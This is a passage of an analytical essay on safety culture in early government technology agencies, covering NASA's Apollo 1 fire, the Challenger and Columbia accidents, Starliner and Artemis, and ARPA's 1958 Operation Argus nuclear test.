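James Webb, NASA's administrator, set up the Review Board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, including Faget, by then head of engineering in Houston, and the head of spacecraft operations at Kennedy. They were therefore examining work they had helped to direct, much as Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had at Windscale. But NASA published the full report of about 3,000 pages within ten weeks, and it was highly critical of the agency.

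The Board never found the exact source of the fire. It thought the most likely source was an electric arc near the floor on the left, where a small metal door could have rubbed against a power cable. The fire destroyed both the cable and the edge of the door, so nobody could prove it. *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the concluding part of NASA's report, lists many failures of safety rigour.

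- North American had not completed 113 significant engineering orders, which are instructions to change the design or the hardware, when it delivered the command module in August 1966. Another 623 followed.
- Nobody knew how many unfinished items there were at delivery.
- Managers issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5:30 pm on the day before the test, and four more pages on the morning itself.
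- A list of everything that had to be ready before the test was incomplete and unsigned. Staff had agreed orally to go ahead.
- The cabin contained equipment that nobody had certified.
- NASA and North American had different rules about where flammable materials could go.
- Nobody had run a vibration test on a complete spacecraft, and the design included no fire protection.

Some of these failures are evidence of disorder but didn't cause the deaths. The Board decided that the late revision had not contributed to the accident, although it left staff too little time to learn the procedure. The Board did find that poor wiring and plumbing had made the cabin unnecessarily hazardous. Investigators also found a wrench socket left inside the spacecraft. Coolant had leaked or spilled at least six times, and its residue could conduct electricity and burn, but there was no good evidence that coolant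 started this fire.

### The case for haste

Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that North American at first assigned too few people to design the command module and still had no workable design two years after winning the contract. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo from Washington, took a team to the company's plant in California, and that December he sent the company's president a severe report. Both the spacecraft and a stage of the Moon rocket were late, and the team had "little confidence" that the company would keep to its schedule.

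The Phillips review is weaker evidence about the cause of the fire than people often claim. It consisted largely of complaints that North American's work was late and badly managed, which gave the company reason to hurry as well as to be careful. NASA witnesses denied that the review had any connection with the accident. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the Apollo 1 command module was on the production line during the review and that nobody could identify the source of the fire, but they did not claim that the problems described in the review had caused it.

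The work at Kennedy gives better evidence of hurry. NASA accepted the command module with its list of unfinished work, and from August 1966 teams worked on it around the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. Workers filled the cabin, replacing faulty parts or carrying out new orders. Technicians twice replaced the unit that supplied the crew's oxygen and cooling. Invention & Technology reports that NASA found nearly 20,000 failures, errors and omissions in the spacecraft. Repeatedly removing and reinstalling equipment in a cramped cabin makes damage to wires more likely.

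Astronauts had also asked for a better hatch. Donald "Deke" Slayton, who ran flight crew operations, told a House subcommittee that the astronauts had proposed 45 changes to the spacecraft. North American made 39 of them and left the other six, including the hatch, for later models. The astronauts wanted the new hatch mainly to make it easier to do spacewalks and to leave the capsule after a flight, so North American wasn't rejecting a safety warning when it postponed the change. But a looser schedule might have allowed the new hatch on the first spacecraft.

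Webb came closest to admitting that the schedule had affected safety. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, quotes his November 1967 testimony about the redesigned capsule. He said that some of its improvements came from knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example of an improvement, but his wording leaves it unclear whether NASA had the relevant knowledge before the fire or gained it afterwards. If he meant before, the schedule helped to determine how much combustible material was in the cabin.

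Critics at the time blamed the deadline. The *New York Times* called the timetable "technically senseless", and Senator William Fulbright traced the tragedy to an inflexible goal. They relied on the Moon landing deadline and the Board's report, and had no evidence that any particular manager had skipped a check to save time.

### The case for a blind spot

NASA and its contractors had plenty of information about oxygen fires. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a doctor working for NASA, reviewed the research on spacecraft atmospheres and warned that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at the contractor North American, published an article stating that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". Oxygen fires broke out at a Navy diving unit, an Air Force base and a company laboratory between 1964 and 1966. The Soviet fire that killed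 Valentin Bondarenko was still secret.

Some warnings went directly to the people in charge. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric wrote to Joseph Shea, the Apollo spacecraft manager in Houston, about the danger of a fire on the ground. *Chariots for Apollo* records that Shea replied in December and enclosed a description of NASA's programme for controlling flammable materials. Three weeks before the fire, NASA's medical director in Houston complained that hazardous materials were harder to keep out of Apollo than out of Mercury or Gemini. Slayton had raised a broader problem in August. In a memorandum included in the NASA chronology that Apollo Explorer reproduces, he told Shea that the management of a crewed vacuum test on another spacecraft had been inadequate.

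These warnings are evidence against the idea that the accident happened because the hazard was new. They look clearer now than they did in 1966, when managers were receiving warnings about many dangers, most of which never hurt anyone. But Hendel had named the gas and the launch pad, and Paige had warned about a fire on the ground, so it's hard to excuse NASA for not rethinking the test.

Past success is the simplest explanation for why NASA underestimated the danger of testing in pure oxygen on the ground. Mercury and Gemini had used pure oxygen both on the pad and in flight, and 19 Americans had flown in six years without serious injury. The astronaut Frank Borman, a member of the Review Board, told the U.S. Senate that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience with such testing. His own Gemini crew had studied fire in flight closely but had not considered it enough for tests on the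 ground. Debus testified that using pure oxygen had been a tradition since the first American spaceflight, in 1961. Staff had considered the possibility of a fire but had no idea how fast one would spread.

NASA also relied too much on a single precaution. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and officials told the Senate they had believed they had removed every source of ignition. That was far too optimistic for a cabin with miles of wiring. The Senate committee concluded that years of success had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

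Staff treated each test without a fire as evidence that using pure oxygen on the pad was safe, even though a fire also needed a spark, and most tests produced none. This resembles the normalization of deviance, except that staff weren't getting used to breaking a rule, because no rule forbade the practice.

By 5 January, the work of joining the spacecraft to the rocket was six days ahead of schedule, which doesn't suggest a last-minute scramble at the pad. NASA had already put that schedule back twice, in November and December, so being ahead of it doesn't prove that the programme was relaxed. It does suggest that nobody needed to drop a fire review in January to save the launch date.

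NASA and North American could also have run a proper fire test before the accident. Afterward, engineers built a full-size mock-up of the cabin, filled it with similar materials and started a fire with a hot wire. The pressure and timing closely matched those of the real fire. They did this within the ten-week investigation, although with far more help than a normal project could expect. Before the accident, NASA and North American had mostly tested materials one at a time, which didn't show how a fire would spread from one to the next. They had years to run the larger test, but it seems nobody thought of it.

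The astronauts also overlooked the risk of fire, though they had the strongest reason to notice it and the right to refuse to enter a spacecraft they thought unsafe. Smithsonian Magazine describes Grissom and other astronauts as increasingly worried about sloppy engineering in late 1966, but Borman testified that none of them seriously considered a fire. He told NASA's managers that he would not have been afraid to enter the cabin on the day of the fire.

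People outside Apollo made the same mistake. Four days after the Apollo fire, two airmen were drawing blood from rabbits in a chamber full of oxygen when a fire killed them both. This happened at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas, the site of one of the earlier oxygen fires. Their experiment had nothing to do with Apollo's launch schedule.

### Thomas Baron's complaints

Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American at Kennedy, complained of poor workmanship, dirty working areas, faulty installation, improper tests and unauthorised departures from the specifications. He didn't believe his complaints were getting past his immediate supervisor.

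In December 1966 Baron shared a hospital room with a technical writer from the space centre, who took the story to NASA on 16 December. That evening the centre's head of launch operations, Rocco Petrone, asked an inspector to find Baron, and the inspector interviewed him twice. On 22 December NASA decided that Baron's complaints were mainly internal matters for North American, and asked the company to investigate and report back. The company interviewed Baron, told Petrone about it without sending a written report, and dismissed Baron on 5 January. Baron gave the inspector a 57-page report on 24 January, and Petrone received a copy on 26 January, the day before the fire.

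The quality of Baron's evidence is hard to judge. He filed so many discrepancy reports that his department ran out of forms, and much of what he told Congress was hearsay. But John Hansel, the company's head of quality control, called him one of the most conscientious inspectors he had ever had and agreed that most of the alleged faults were real. Company officials later accepted about half of the charges. Baron and his family died in a collision between their car and a train a week after he testified in April.

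NASA's history of the launch centre concludes that none of the faults Baron reported was serious enough to cause a disaster. This conclusion is too confident, because the source of the fire is unknown and the Board found bad wiring in the same spacecraft. But Baron did not predict an oxygen fire, and correcting every fault on his list would have left the oxygen and most of the flammable material in place.

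NASA's handling of Baron's complaints is more revealing than the complaints themselves. The agency listened to him but referred the matter to the company he was complaining about. An independent safety authority could have done its own inspection of the spacecraft and delayed the test until it had answers.

### How much haste explains

The Board named six conditions that led to the disaster. Haste had a different share in each.

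| Condition | Evidence that haste contributed | Evidence of another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabin full of oxygen | Pure oxygen was simpler than a mixture, which may have suited a tight schedule | Mercury and Gemini used it, and a 1965 review judged it safer |
| Combustible materials throughout | Webb's testimony about the schedule | Nobody had tested a whole cabin |
| Vulnerable wiring | Hundreds of late changes in a cramped cabin | Poor supervision and training at North American |
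| Vulnerable coolant pipes | Repeated removal and repair | Weak joints in the original design |
| No quick way out | A new hatch had to wait for later models | Designers feared that a quick hatch might open in space |
| No rescue or medical teams | Little | The test did not count as hazardous |

Haste probably made a spark more likely and may have left more flammable material in the cabin. It is a much weaker explanation for the oxygen and the absence of rescue teams. With two more years, the programme might have had tidier wiring, but it would probably still have filled the cabin with pure oxygen on the pad, because every earlier American crew had trained that way.

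The inquiries had some reason to prefer this kind of answer. NASA wanted to keep its Moon date, and most of the Board worked for NASA. The Senate committee also supported the date, which it considered essential to managing the programme. When Senator Walter Mondale first asked about the Phillips report, in February 1967, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Congress eventually obtained it from an unofficial source, and Mondale accused the officials of deliberately misleading the committee. But the case for a blind spot doesn't depend on what those officials said, since Roth, Hendel and Paige all gave their warnings before the fire.

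The fire is less closely linked to NASA's founding than to the Moon deadline. Debus dated the habit of testing in pure oxygen to 1961, so it came from the agency's hurried early years. But managers reviewed the choice in 1965, when they had more time and much more money, and kept it. Continued success seems to explain why the habit survived better than NASA's founding does.

### What NASA changed

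NASA reclassified all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous and required emergency training for the staff who supported them. It put fire-fighting and rescue equipment on the pad, along with a slide wire that could carry people to the ground from more than 60 metres up within seconds.

NASA also set up flight safety offices, separate from the programme offices, at its headquarters and field centres. In Houston, it merged most of the existing safety groups into one office under the centre's director and added experienced contract engineers from late 1967. The office's staff took part in design reviews and prepared a formal hazard analysis before each mission. Rice explains that a known hazard stayed on their list until engineers fixed it or both the safety office and the Apollo spacecraft office accepted the risk. At Kennedy, test conductors had to send every change in procedure to the safety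 office for approval. With these powers, the safety offices were much closer to an independent authority than they had been in their old advisory role.

Congress added an outside check in NASA's authorisation act for the 1968 budget year, which required the administrator to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and advise on hazards. The panel could not stop a launch. It was still in place when NASA lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

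The most controversial measure was a one-year, $73 million contract with Boeing to help NASA check that the parts of Apollo fitted together. Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy, where many staff considered the contract a public relations exercise. Part of the Boeing team's job was to check a rocket stage that Boeing itself had built. But the team found wrongly marked pipes for propellants and gases that might have caused a disaster.

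North American redesigned the cabin. The new hatch swung outward, needed only half a pound of force and opened in about three seconds. Engineers covered exposed wires and pipes and replaced the nylon in the spacesuits with a fireproof cloth made of glass fibre. The Senate committee considered strict control of combustible materials more important than any other change.

NASA took longer to decide what to do about the oxygen. At first it planned to keep the cabin's pure oxygen, because a mixture of gases created other risks, such as decompression sickness if the cabin lost pressure. After about a year and a half of tests, it chose 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the launch pad. At sea-level pressure, that mixture contains about half as much oxygen as the Apollo 1 cabin did. After launch, the cabin atmosphere gradually changed to pure oxygen at 5 psi.

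NASA and North American also replaced several senior managers. George Low took over the Apollo spacecraft from Shea in April 1967. In Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he recalls that not knowing the exact cause of the fire made matters worse, because several parts of the spacecraft probably had flaws. North American hired a former president of Martin, a rival company, to run its space division.

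The Board had wanted safety to come before the target date, and the Senate committee agreed, although it still urged NASA to aim for a landing by the end of 1969. Brooke and Percy went further, arguing that a landing in the next decade would "in no way be a political or technical disaster". Astronauts did not fly in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968, about 20 months after the original launch date. Uncrewed flights continued during the pause, and the delay gave engineers time to catch up on the lunar lander, the Saturn V rocket and the onboard computers, which all had problems too. Slayton later thought that without the fire NASA might never have reached the Moon, because the investigation uncovered so many other faults. NASA landed there in July 1969, five months before the target date.

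## Did NASA's founding culture last?

In *The decay of NASA's technical culture*, the political scientist Howard McCurdy (1989) argued that NASA built habits in its first decade that supported very high reliability, and that these habits had eroded since 1970. This counts against the idea that a hurried founding made NASA careless, because its early years should then look at least as bad as its later ones.

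### What the young agency did well

NASA's founding habits were in-house skill, hands-on work and heavy testing. Contractors built most of its hardware, but NASA's own engineers also ran test stands, did research and worked on real parts, so they could tell when a contractor was wrong. Many had brought these habits from the older laboratories and rocket teams that NASA absorbed.

McCurdy's 1993 book *Inside NASA* draws on archives and in-depth interviews with the agency's officials. According to *ASK Bookshelf*, a review in NASA's own management magazine, *ASK Magazine*, the book describes early managers who expected failures and engineers who could voice warnings freely. After the Moon landings NASA had to shrink its staff, so it let craft and technical workers go and bought the same services from contractors. Many of its scientists and engineers became contract administrators. McCurdy thought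 this shift changed the technical culture more than anything else. People at NASA kept mostly the same assumptions about good engineering, but their daily practice changed.

In an essay in ASK Magazine's *Special Issue NASA's 50th* (2008), McCurdy cited a 2006 survey in which NASA's professional staff agreed by six to one that the agency had handed too much basic engineering and science work to contractors. He also compared 23 low-cost projects from 1992 to 2005. All those that had a single centre in charge, enough money for their complexity and a technically competent team succeeded. Half of those that lacked two or more of these failed.

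This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Twenty-three projects is a small sample, and McCurdy may have known which had failed when he judged how well each was run. A failed space probe is also not a safety lapse. People who helped win the Moon race may remember those years too favorably.

McCurdy's essay also describes NASA's early problems. The first six Ranger probes, sent to photograph the Moon, all failed, and Congress blamed poor project management. Half of the first 20 test flights of the Titan II, the missile NASA had chosen to launch its Gemini crews, fell short of expectations. Webb, the administrator, then brought in Air Force officers who knew how to manage large missile projects, and reorganised the agency twice. The last three Rangers succeeded in 1964 and 1965. J. D. Burke, who managed the first five, writes in the same issue that both the Americans and the Soviets were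 "in too much of a hurry at the beginning".

Haste lowered the quality of NASA's early work, but the agency corrected much of the problem within about five years. The Apollo 1 fire fits McCurdy's account less well, because it happened in the ninth year of the decade he describes as strong. Engineers had warned about oxygen fires, so freedom to speak was not enough to make managers act.

### The risk estimate that NASA dropped

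Early in the Apollo programme, NASA asked General Electric to estimate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. Analysts make such estimates by listing the ways each part can fail, giving each failure a probability and combining the probabilities. The estimated chance of success can be alarmingly low even when every part is reliable. If a spacecraft needs 1,000 parts to work and each is 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them work is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

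General Electric estimated that Apollo had a less than 5% chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that NASA's leadership feared the numbers could do irreparable harm and ended the risk analysis.

The estimate was far too pessimistic. Six of the seven Apollo crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If the chance of success had been 5% each time, the odds of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. NASA had good reason to distrust the number, but it gave up the method instead of improving the inputs. For the next two decades it relied mainly on lists of the parts whose failure could kill a crew, which did not show how likely those failures were.

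Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, has argued that NASA's attitude to risk changed after Apollo and that this affected the design of the space shuttle. Apollo's managers thought the danger was high and worked to reduce it, and they gave the crew a rocket that could pull the capsule away from a failing launcher. The shuttle's planners took Apollo's success as a sign that NASA's spacecraft were safe. They put the crew beside the fuel tank instead of above it and used solid-fuel boosters, which cannot be shut down after ignition. The two pilots on the first test flights had ejection seats, but NASA later removed the seats, and larger crews had no way to escape during the first two minutes of flight.

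Cost and weight were also reasons not to build an escape system, so a risk estimate might not have changed the design. But without one, officials had little to check their beliefs about safety against. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches, but it lost two in 135 flights.

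### The promise of cheap, frequent flights

The pressures on the shuttle dated from about 1970, when NASA was 12 years old. Congress and the White House had cut its budget, and the agency needed a new project. To win President Nixon's approval in January 1972, NASA promised a reusable vehicle that would fly dozens of times a year and carry nearly all American satellites at low cost. The budget office limited development funding, which favoured solid-fuel boosters because they were cheaper to develop.

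NASA declared the shuttle operational in July 1982, after four flights. It launched nine flights in 1985, the most it ever launched in a year, and planned 15 for 1986. Meanwhile, it had cut its safety and quality staff by about 70% since 1970, according to figures that Senator Albert Gore released after the Challenger accident. The agency's total staff had shrunk by roughly a third.

### Challenger

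Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. At ignition the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring outward within a fraction of a second to keep it sealed. The design did not allow for any gas to reach the rings, but some did, and engineers gradually came to accept the damage.

- **November 1981:** On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick. Engineers found a likely cause, and tests later showed that a ring with nearly twice that damage would still seal.
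- **December 1982:** NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, but kept flying it.
- **February 1984:** Erosion appeared again. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, judged it an acceptable risk.
- **January 1985:** On the coldest launch so far, with the joint at 53°F (12°C), gas blew past primary rings in two joints.
- **April 1985:** A primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and gas damaged the backup. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal restriction on launches that July, then waived it for every later flight.

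Engineers sometimes argued that a shuttle O-ring eroded by a third of its radius still had a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected this reasoning. He argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage, the design has failed and there is no safety margin.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching with the boosters' O-rings below 53°F, because cold makes rubber stiff and slow to spring back. NASA managers disputed the data, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster program, asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break from the conference call, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Contractors normally had to show a flight was safe, but that night the engineers had to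 prove it was unsafe, and they couldn't. Nobody from NASA's safety staff was on the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

The Thiokol engineers' evidence was weaker than it needed to be because their charts left out most flights with no damage. When the presidential commission included those flights, it found that the O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

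In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on interviews and more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents, Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules. She had begun her research expecting to find, as many people had concluded, that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable and presented their reasoning at a formal review. The accepted level of damage then became the baseline for judging the next flight. She called this the normalization of deviance, a process with no single moment when someone decides to break a safety norm.

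Vaughan thought NASA's promises in the 1970s had made production pressure part of everyday work, so that staff weighed cost and schedule without noticing. Each level of review also condensed the engineers' doubts, so senior officials saw little sign of trouble. Her account explains the years of flights with damaged O-rings better than the evening before Challenger's launch, when managers overruled engineers who objected openly, and neither depends on how NASA began.

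### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Shuttle fuel tanks were not supposed to shed foam, but investigators found that they had done so on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down or let the requests drop. As with Challenger, engineers had to show that something was wrong before managers would look.

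NASA had also promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had Vaughan on its staff, concluded that NASA's culture and history had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure. *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004), by BST, a consulting firm NASA hired after the accident, quotes the board's list of organisational causes. The list begins with the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved, followed by years of tight budgets, shifting priorities, schedule pressure and the pretence that the shuttle was a finished vehicle. The board also criticised "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". The history it blamed therefore starts around 1970. This is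 still a kind of imprinting, but it happened to the shuttle programme, when NASA was short of money, rather than to the agency at its founding.

BST surveyed staff at all 11 NASA sites, and about 45% of NASA's employees replied. They gave very high marks to teamwork among colleagues, but many did not feel comfortable raising safety concerns with management. BST had a commercial interest in finding a problem, since it was proposing a three-year plan to fix it. But it usefully distinguished industrial safety, such as preventing falls, from mission safety. An organisation can be good at one and poor at the other, as Hanford was.

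### Safety bodies after each accident

NASA strengthened its safety organisation after every fatal accident.

| Year | What NASA or Congress set up |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Flight safety offices separate from the programme offices, after Apollo 1 |
| 1968 | The outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after Apollo 1 |
| 1986 | A headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality, after Challenger |
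| 2003 | The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses, after Columbia |
| 2005 | A technical authority, in which engineers outside programme management rule on waivers of technical requirements |
| 2006 | The NASA Safety Center, for training, audits and mishap investigation |
| 2009 | A formal safety culture programme, with staff surveys and training |

NASA's safety culture programme built on the work of the psychologist James Reason. It encourages staff to report problems, treats honest mistakes fairly and tries to learn from both. It began 51 years after NASA was founded, so it is hard to attribute to the founders.

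NASA's record between Challenger and Columbia suggests that such reforms weaken with time. BST suspected that the improvements after 1986 had not become part of the wider culture because NASA treated them as a project with an end date. The 2005 reform came closest to creating an independent safety authority, because it took waiver decisions away from managers who had a schedule to meet.

### Starliner and Artemis

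In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would not depend on a single company. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first flew with a crew in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it temporarily lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. Its astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had expected to be away for up to two weeks. NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

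In February 2026 NASA released its investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, who had become administrator two months earlier, admitted that the agency had let wanting two providers influence engineering and operational decisions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts. The investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant".

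The findings support McCurdy's argument about contractors. According to Aerospace America, NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the Starliner capsule with confidence. In a mid-2026 audit, NASA's inspector general reported that the agency was uncertain when Starliner would be certified to carry people (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). By September, NASA did not expect to put astronauts in it before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

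The other recent test was the heat shield on Orion, the capsule for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. When an uncrewed Orion came back in December 2022, its shield had lost pieces of charred material in more than 100 places. Gas had built up inside the shield's blocks and cracked them. NASA decided to fly a crew with the same kind of shield, but on a steeper return path that gave the gas less time to build up.

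Flying again with a known defect resembles the O-ring story, but this time NASA had identified the cause and changed the flight to reduce the damage, whereas the shuttle kept flying on the same joint in the same way. The outside check was late, however. NASA announced its decision in December 2024, and David, a space journalist, quotes the safety panel's report on that year, which said that its members had not yet reviewed the engineering details.

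Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA's review in October counted nine damaged spots on the heat shield, against 103 on the earlier flight (EconoTimes, *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss*, 2026). An *Ars Technica* article, reposted in *Raumfahrt* (2026), reports that the panel found the shield's condition "highly satisfying". The changed reentry cut the distance the capsule could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer places to land in bad weather. NASA plans to use a more permeable material from the next flight. The small amount of damage is stronger evidence of safety than the landing itself, since a flight with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster would usually land safely too.

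The panel also praised Isaacman's leadership. Its chair, Susan Helms, thought that admitting the Starliner failures had basically turned the culture around "with that one step". This seems premature. BST had distinguished an organisation's climate, which shifts quickly with its leaders' attention, from its culture, which changes more slowly.

NASA still faces pressures close to those McCurdy described in 1989. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) describes the panel's warnings about staff losses, unstable budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. SpaceQ reports that cuts would leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960, and that buying flights as a service blurs who is accountable for safety.

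Rivalry with China now adds a deadline. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that Isaacman is determined to land astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China does. The Artemis IV mission is due to make the landing in 2028. In October 2026 the panel said it would formally recommend re-examining the plan. The plan depends on refuelling a lander in space with extremely cold propellants, which nobody has done. NASA requires one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but no rehearsal of the flight back up to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, also called the timeline a challenge.

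Rivalry with China is a reason for NASA's schedule, but so far no investigation has traced a safety lapse to it. The Starliner investigation blamed the wish to have two American companies flying crews. NASA has also slowed down where the panel asked it to. Since 2023 the panel had criticised the number of untried steps in Artemis III, which was planned as the programme's first landing, and in 2026 Isaacman turned the mission into a practice flight in Earth orbit.

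### Imprint or decay?

The best evidence that early habits lasted is that NASA dropped its risk estimate and went without the method for about 20 years, though it did so during the Moon programme, not at its founding. Overconfidence may also have lasted. A Senate committee criticised NASA for it after the Apollo fire, and the Columbia board made much the same complaint 36 years later. But any organisation with a long run of successes may become overconfident.

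Decay explains the loss of hands-on work and safety staff after 1970, but not why the shuttle became safer. In 2011 NASA's analysts, by then using the kind of calculation the agency had dropped in the 1960s, estimated that the risk of losing a shuttle had fallen from about 1 in 10 on the early flights to about 1 in 90 on the last ones. Engineers had fixed many faults, including those that caused the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA also flew 87 shuttle missions in a row between those accidents without losing a crew, which is hard to reconcile with steady decline.

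Deadlines and promises seem to explain more of NASA's accidents than the agency's age or founding culture does. But the evidence for this comes mostly from accident inquiries, which leave out the successful launches.

Accident counts can't show whether NASA's founding culture lasted. NASA flew 31 crewed missions before the shuttle without a death in flight, but it would have had a 63% chance of doing so even if each mission had carried the shuttle's average risk of a fatal accident, 2 in 135. The Apollo 1 crew also died on the ground during this period.

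Around 1970 NASA also lost its deadline, much of its budget and many of its experienced staff, and began designing a new kind of spacecraft. Because its age, its funding and the danger of its work all changed together, studying NASA alone cannot separate their effects. The European Space Agency began in 1975 after long negotiation, but it has never launched astronauts itself, so it provides no comparison. The Soviet Soyuz programme is a closer match. Four cosmonauts died on two Soyuz flights by 1971, and none died in the next 50 years. NASA lost no one in flight until its 28th year, although both programmes began in the same race.

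## How did ARPA handle the hazards of its projects?

ARPA (later DARPA, with a D for Defense) was founded in response to Sputnik, as NASA was, but it had no single goal like the Moon landing. DARPA's *ARPA is born* dates the agency from 7 February 1958, four months after the launch, when Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed the directive that created it. Its first projects were in space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel. NASA and the military services soon took over most of the space projects, and ARPA's yearly budget fell from about $500 million to just over $200 million by 1961.

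### An agency without laboratories

In November 1957, before he hired a director, McElroy planned for ARPA to have a small staff that would pay other people to do research. The first director, Roy Johnson, declined to take over von Braun's Army rocket team and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory because his management adviser warned that running laboratories would burden the agency. ARPA had about 70 professional staff by June 1959 and seldom had more than 100 afterwards. Perhaps 50 of them managed projects, each responsible for $4 million to $5 million of research a year. From the early 1960s, ARPA's directors preferred to recruit scientists for about two years at a time.

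ARPA usually placed contracts through the Army, Navy or Air Force. It told a service office what the research was for and when to report, and that office wrote the contract and often supervised the work. Responsibility for physical hazards therefore stayed with whoever owned the laboratory, ship or test range. The Pentagon made this division explicit in 1960, when it gave ARPA a small programme on the toxicity of rocket propellants and other military chemicals. ARPA would monitor the toxicology, but the military departments would decide how dangerous the chemicals were to workers and the environment. The programme had left ARPA by the 1963 budget year.

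This arrangement limited what ARPA lost when research failed. ARPA kept funding an electronically steered radar that most experts doubted, and the design changed military radar. It also spent about $18 million a year on a search for better rocket propellants that had produced no breakthrough by 1960. ARPA had no laboratories or standing committees to defend a failing project, so a director could close one quickly, and ARPA closed many in the late 1960s.

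In such cases the loss is money and time, and the people who took the risk soon find out that it failed. But when a project harms people, the victims may never have agreed to the risk, and an illness can appear decades after the project's manager has left. An agency can tolerate failed research and still be strict about harm, but ARPA left it largely to others to guard against harm.

### Operation Argus

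In late 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, suggested that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would fill part of its magnetic field with fast electrons, which might disrupt radar and damage enemy warheads. *Operation ARGUS 1958*, the Defense Department's official account (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982), reports that the test was planned and carried out in five months, when a year or more was normal. Planners were hurrying because nuclear tests might be banned, and they aimed to finish by 1 September.

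- **6 March 1958:** President Eisenhower approved a test of the idea.
- **4 April:** The Pentagon put ARPA, then eight weeks old, in overall charge.
- **1 May:** Eisenhower approved the operation itself.
- **1 August:** The USS Norton Sound left California with three missiles.
- **27 August, 30 August and 6 September:** The ship fired them over the South Atlantic, each with a warhead of one to two kilotons.

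ARPA supplied direction and about $9 million. The military's nuclear weapons organisation ran the operation, and the Navy provided nine ships and about 4,500 men.

The missile tests show the rush most clearly. Engineers fired four missiles with dummy warheads off California. One failed after 25 seconds. Another broke up within three seconds, and its upper stage and warhead container landed within 300 feet (about 90 metres) of the ship. The engineers changed the design, and the next missile flew well on 24 July. There was no time for another test, so the ship sailed with live warheads after one successful flight of the corrected missile.

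Secrecy also weakened the precautions. The task force's commander wrote that security ruled out the usual kind of radiation safety programme for a nuclear test. No unit was specifically assigned to run one. The plan set no limit on exposure, and the crews did not know about it. The limit at the Pacific tests that summer was 3.75 roentgens in 13 weeks. The commander did not declare a danger zone. Instead, aircraft searched for other ships within 300 nautical miles. Sailors made the Norton Sound as airtight as they could and rigged extra hoses to wash down its deck, and observers wore dark goggles in case a warhead exploded early.

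The Navy had 4,000 film badges, which record radiation, and used 264. Jones and colleagues estimate that 217 hung on the ships and that pilots, warhead handlers and a scientific observer wore the other 47. Twenty-one badges showed some radiation. The highest personal reading was 0.010 rem, about half the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operation ARGUS* (2021). The original badge records are lost, so these figures come from a summary in the commander's report.

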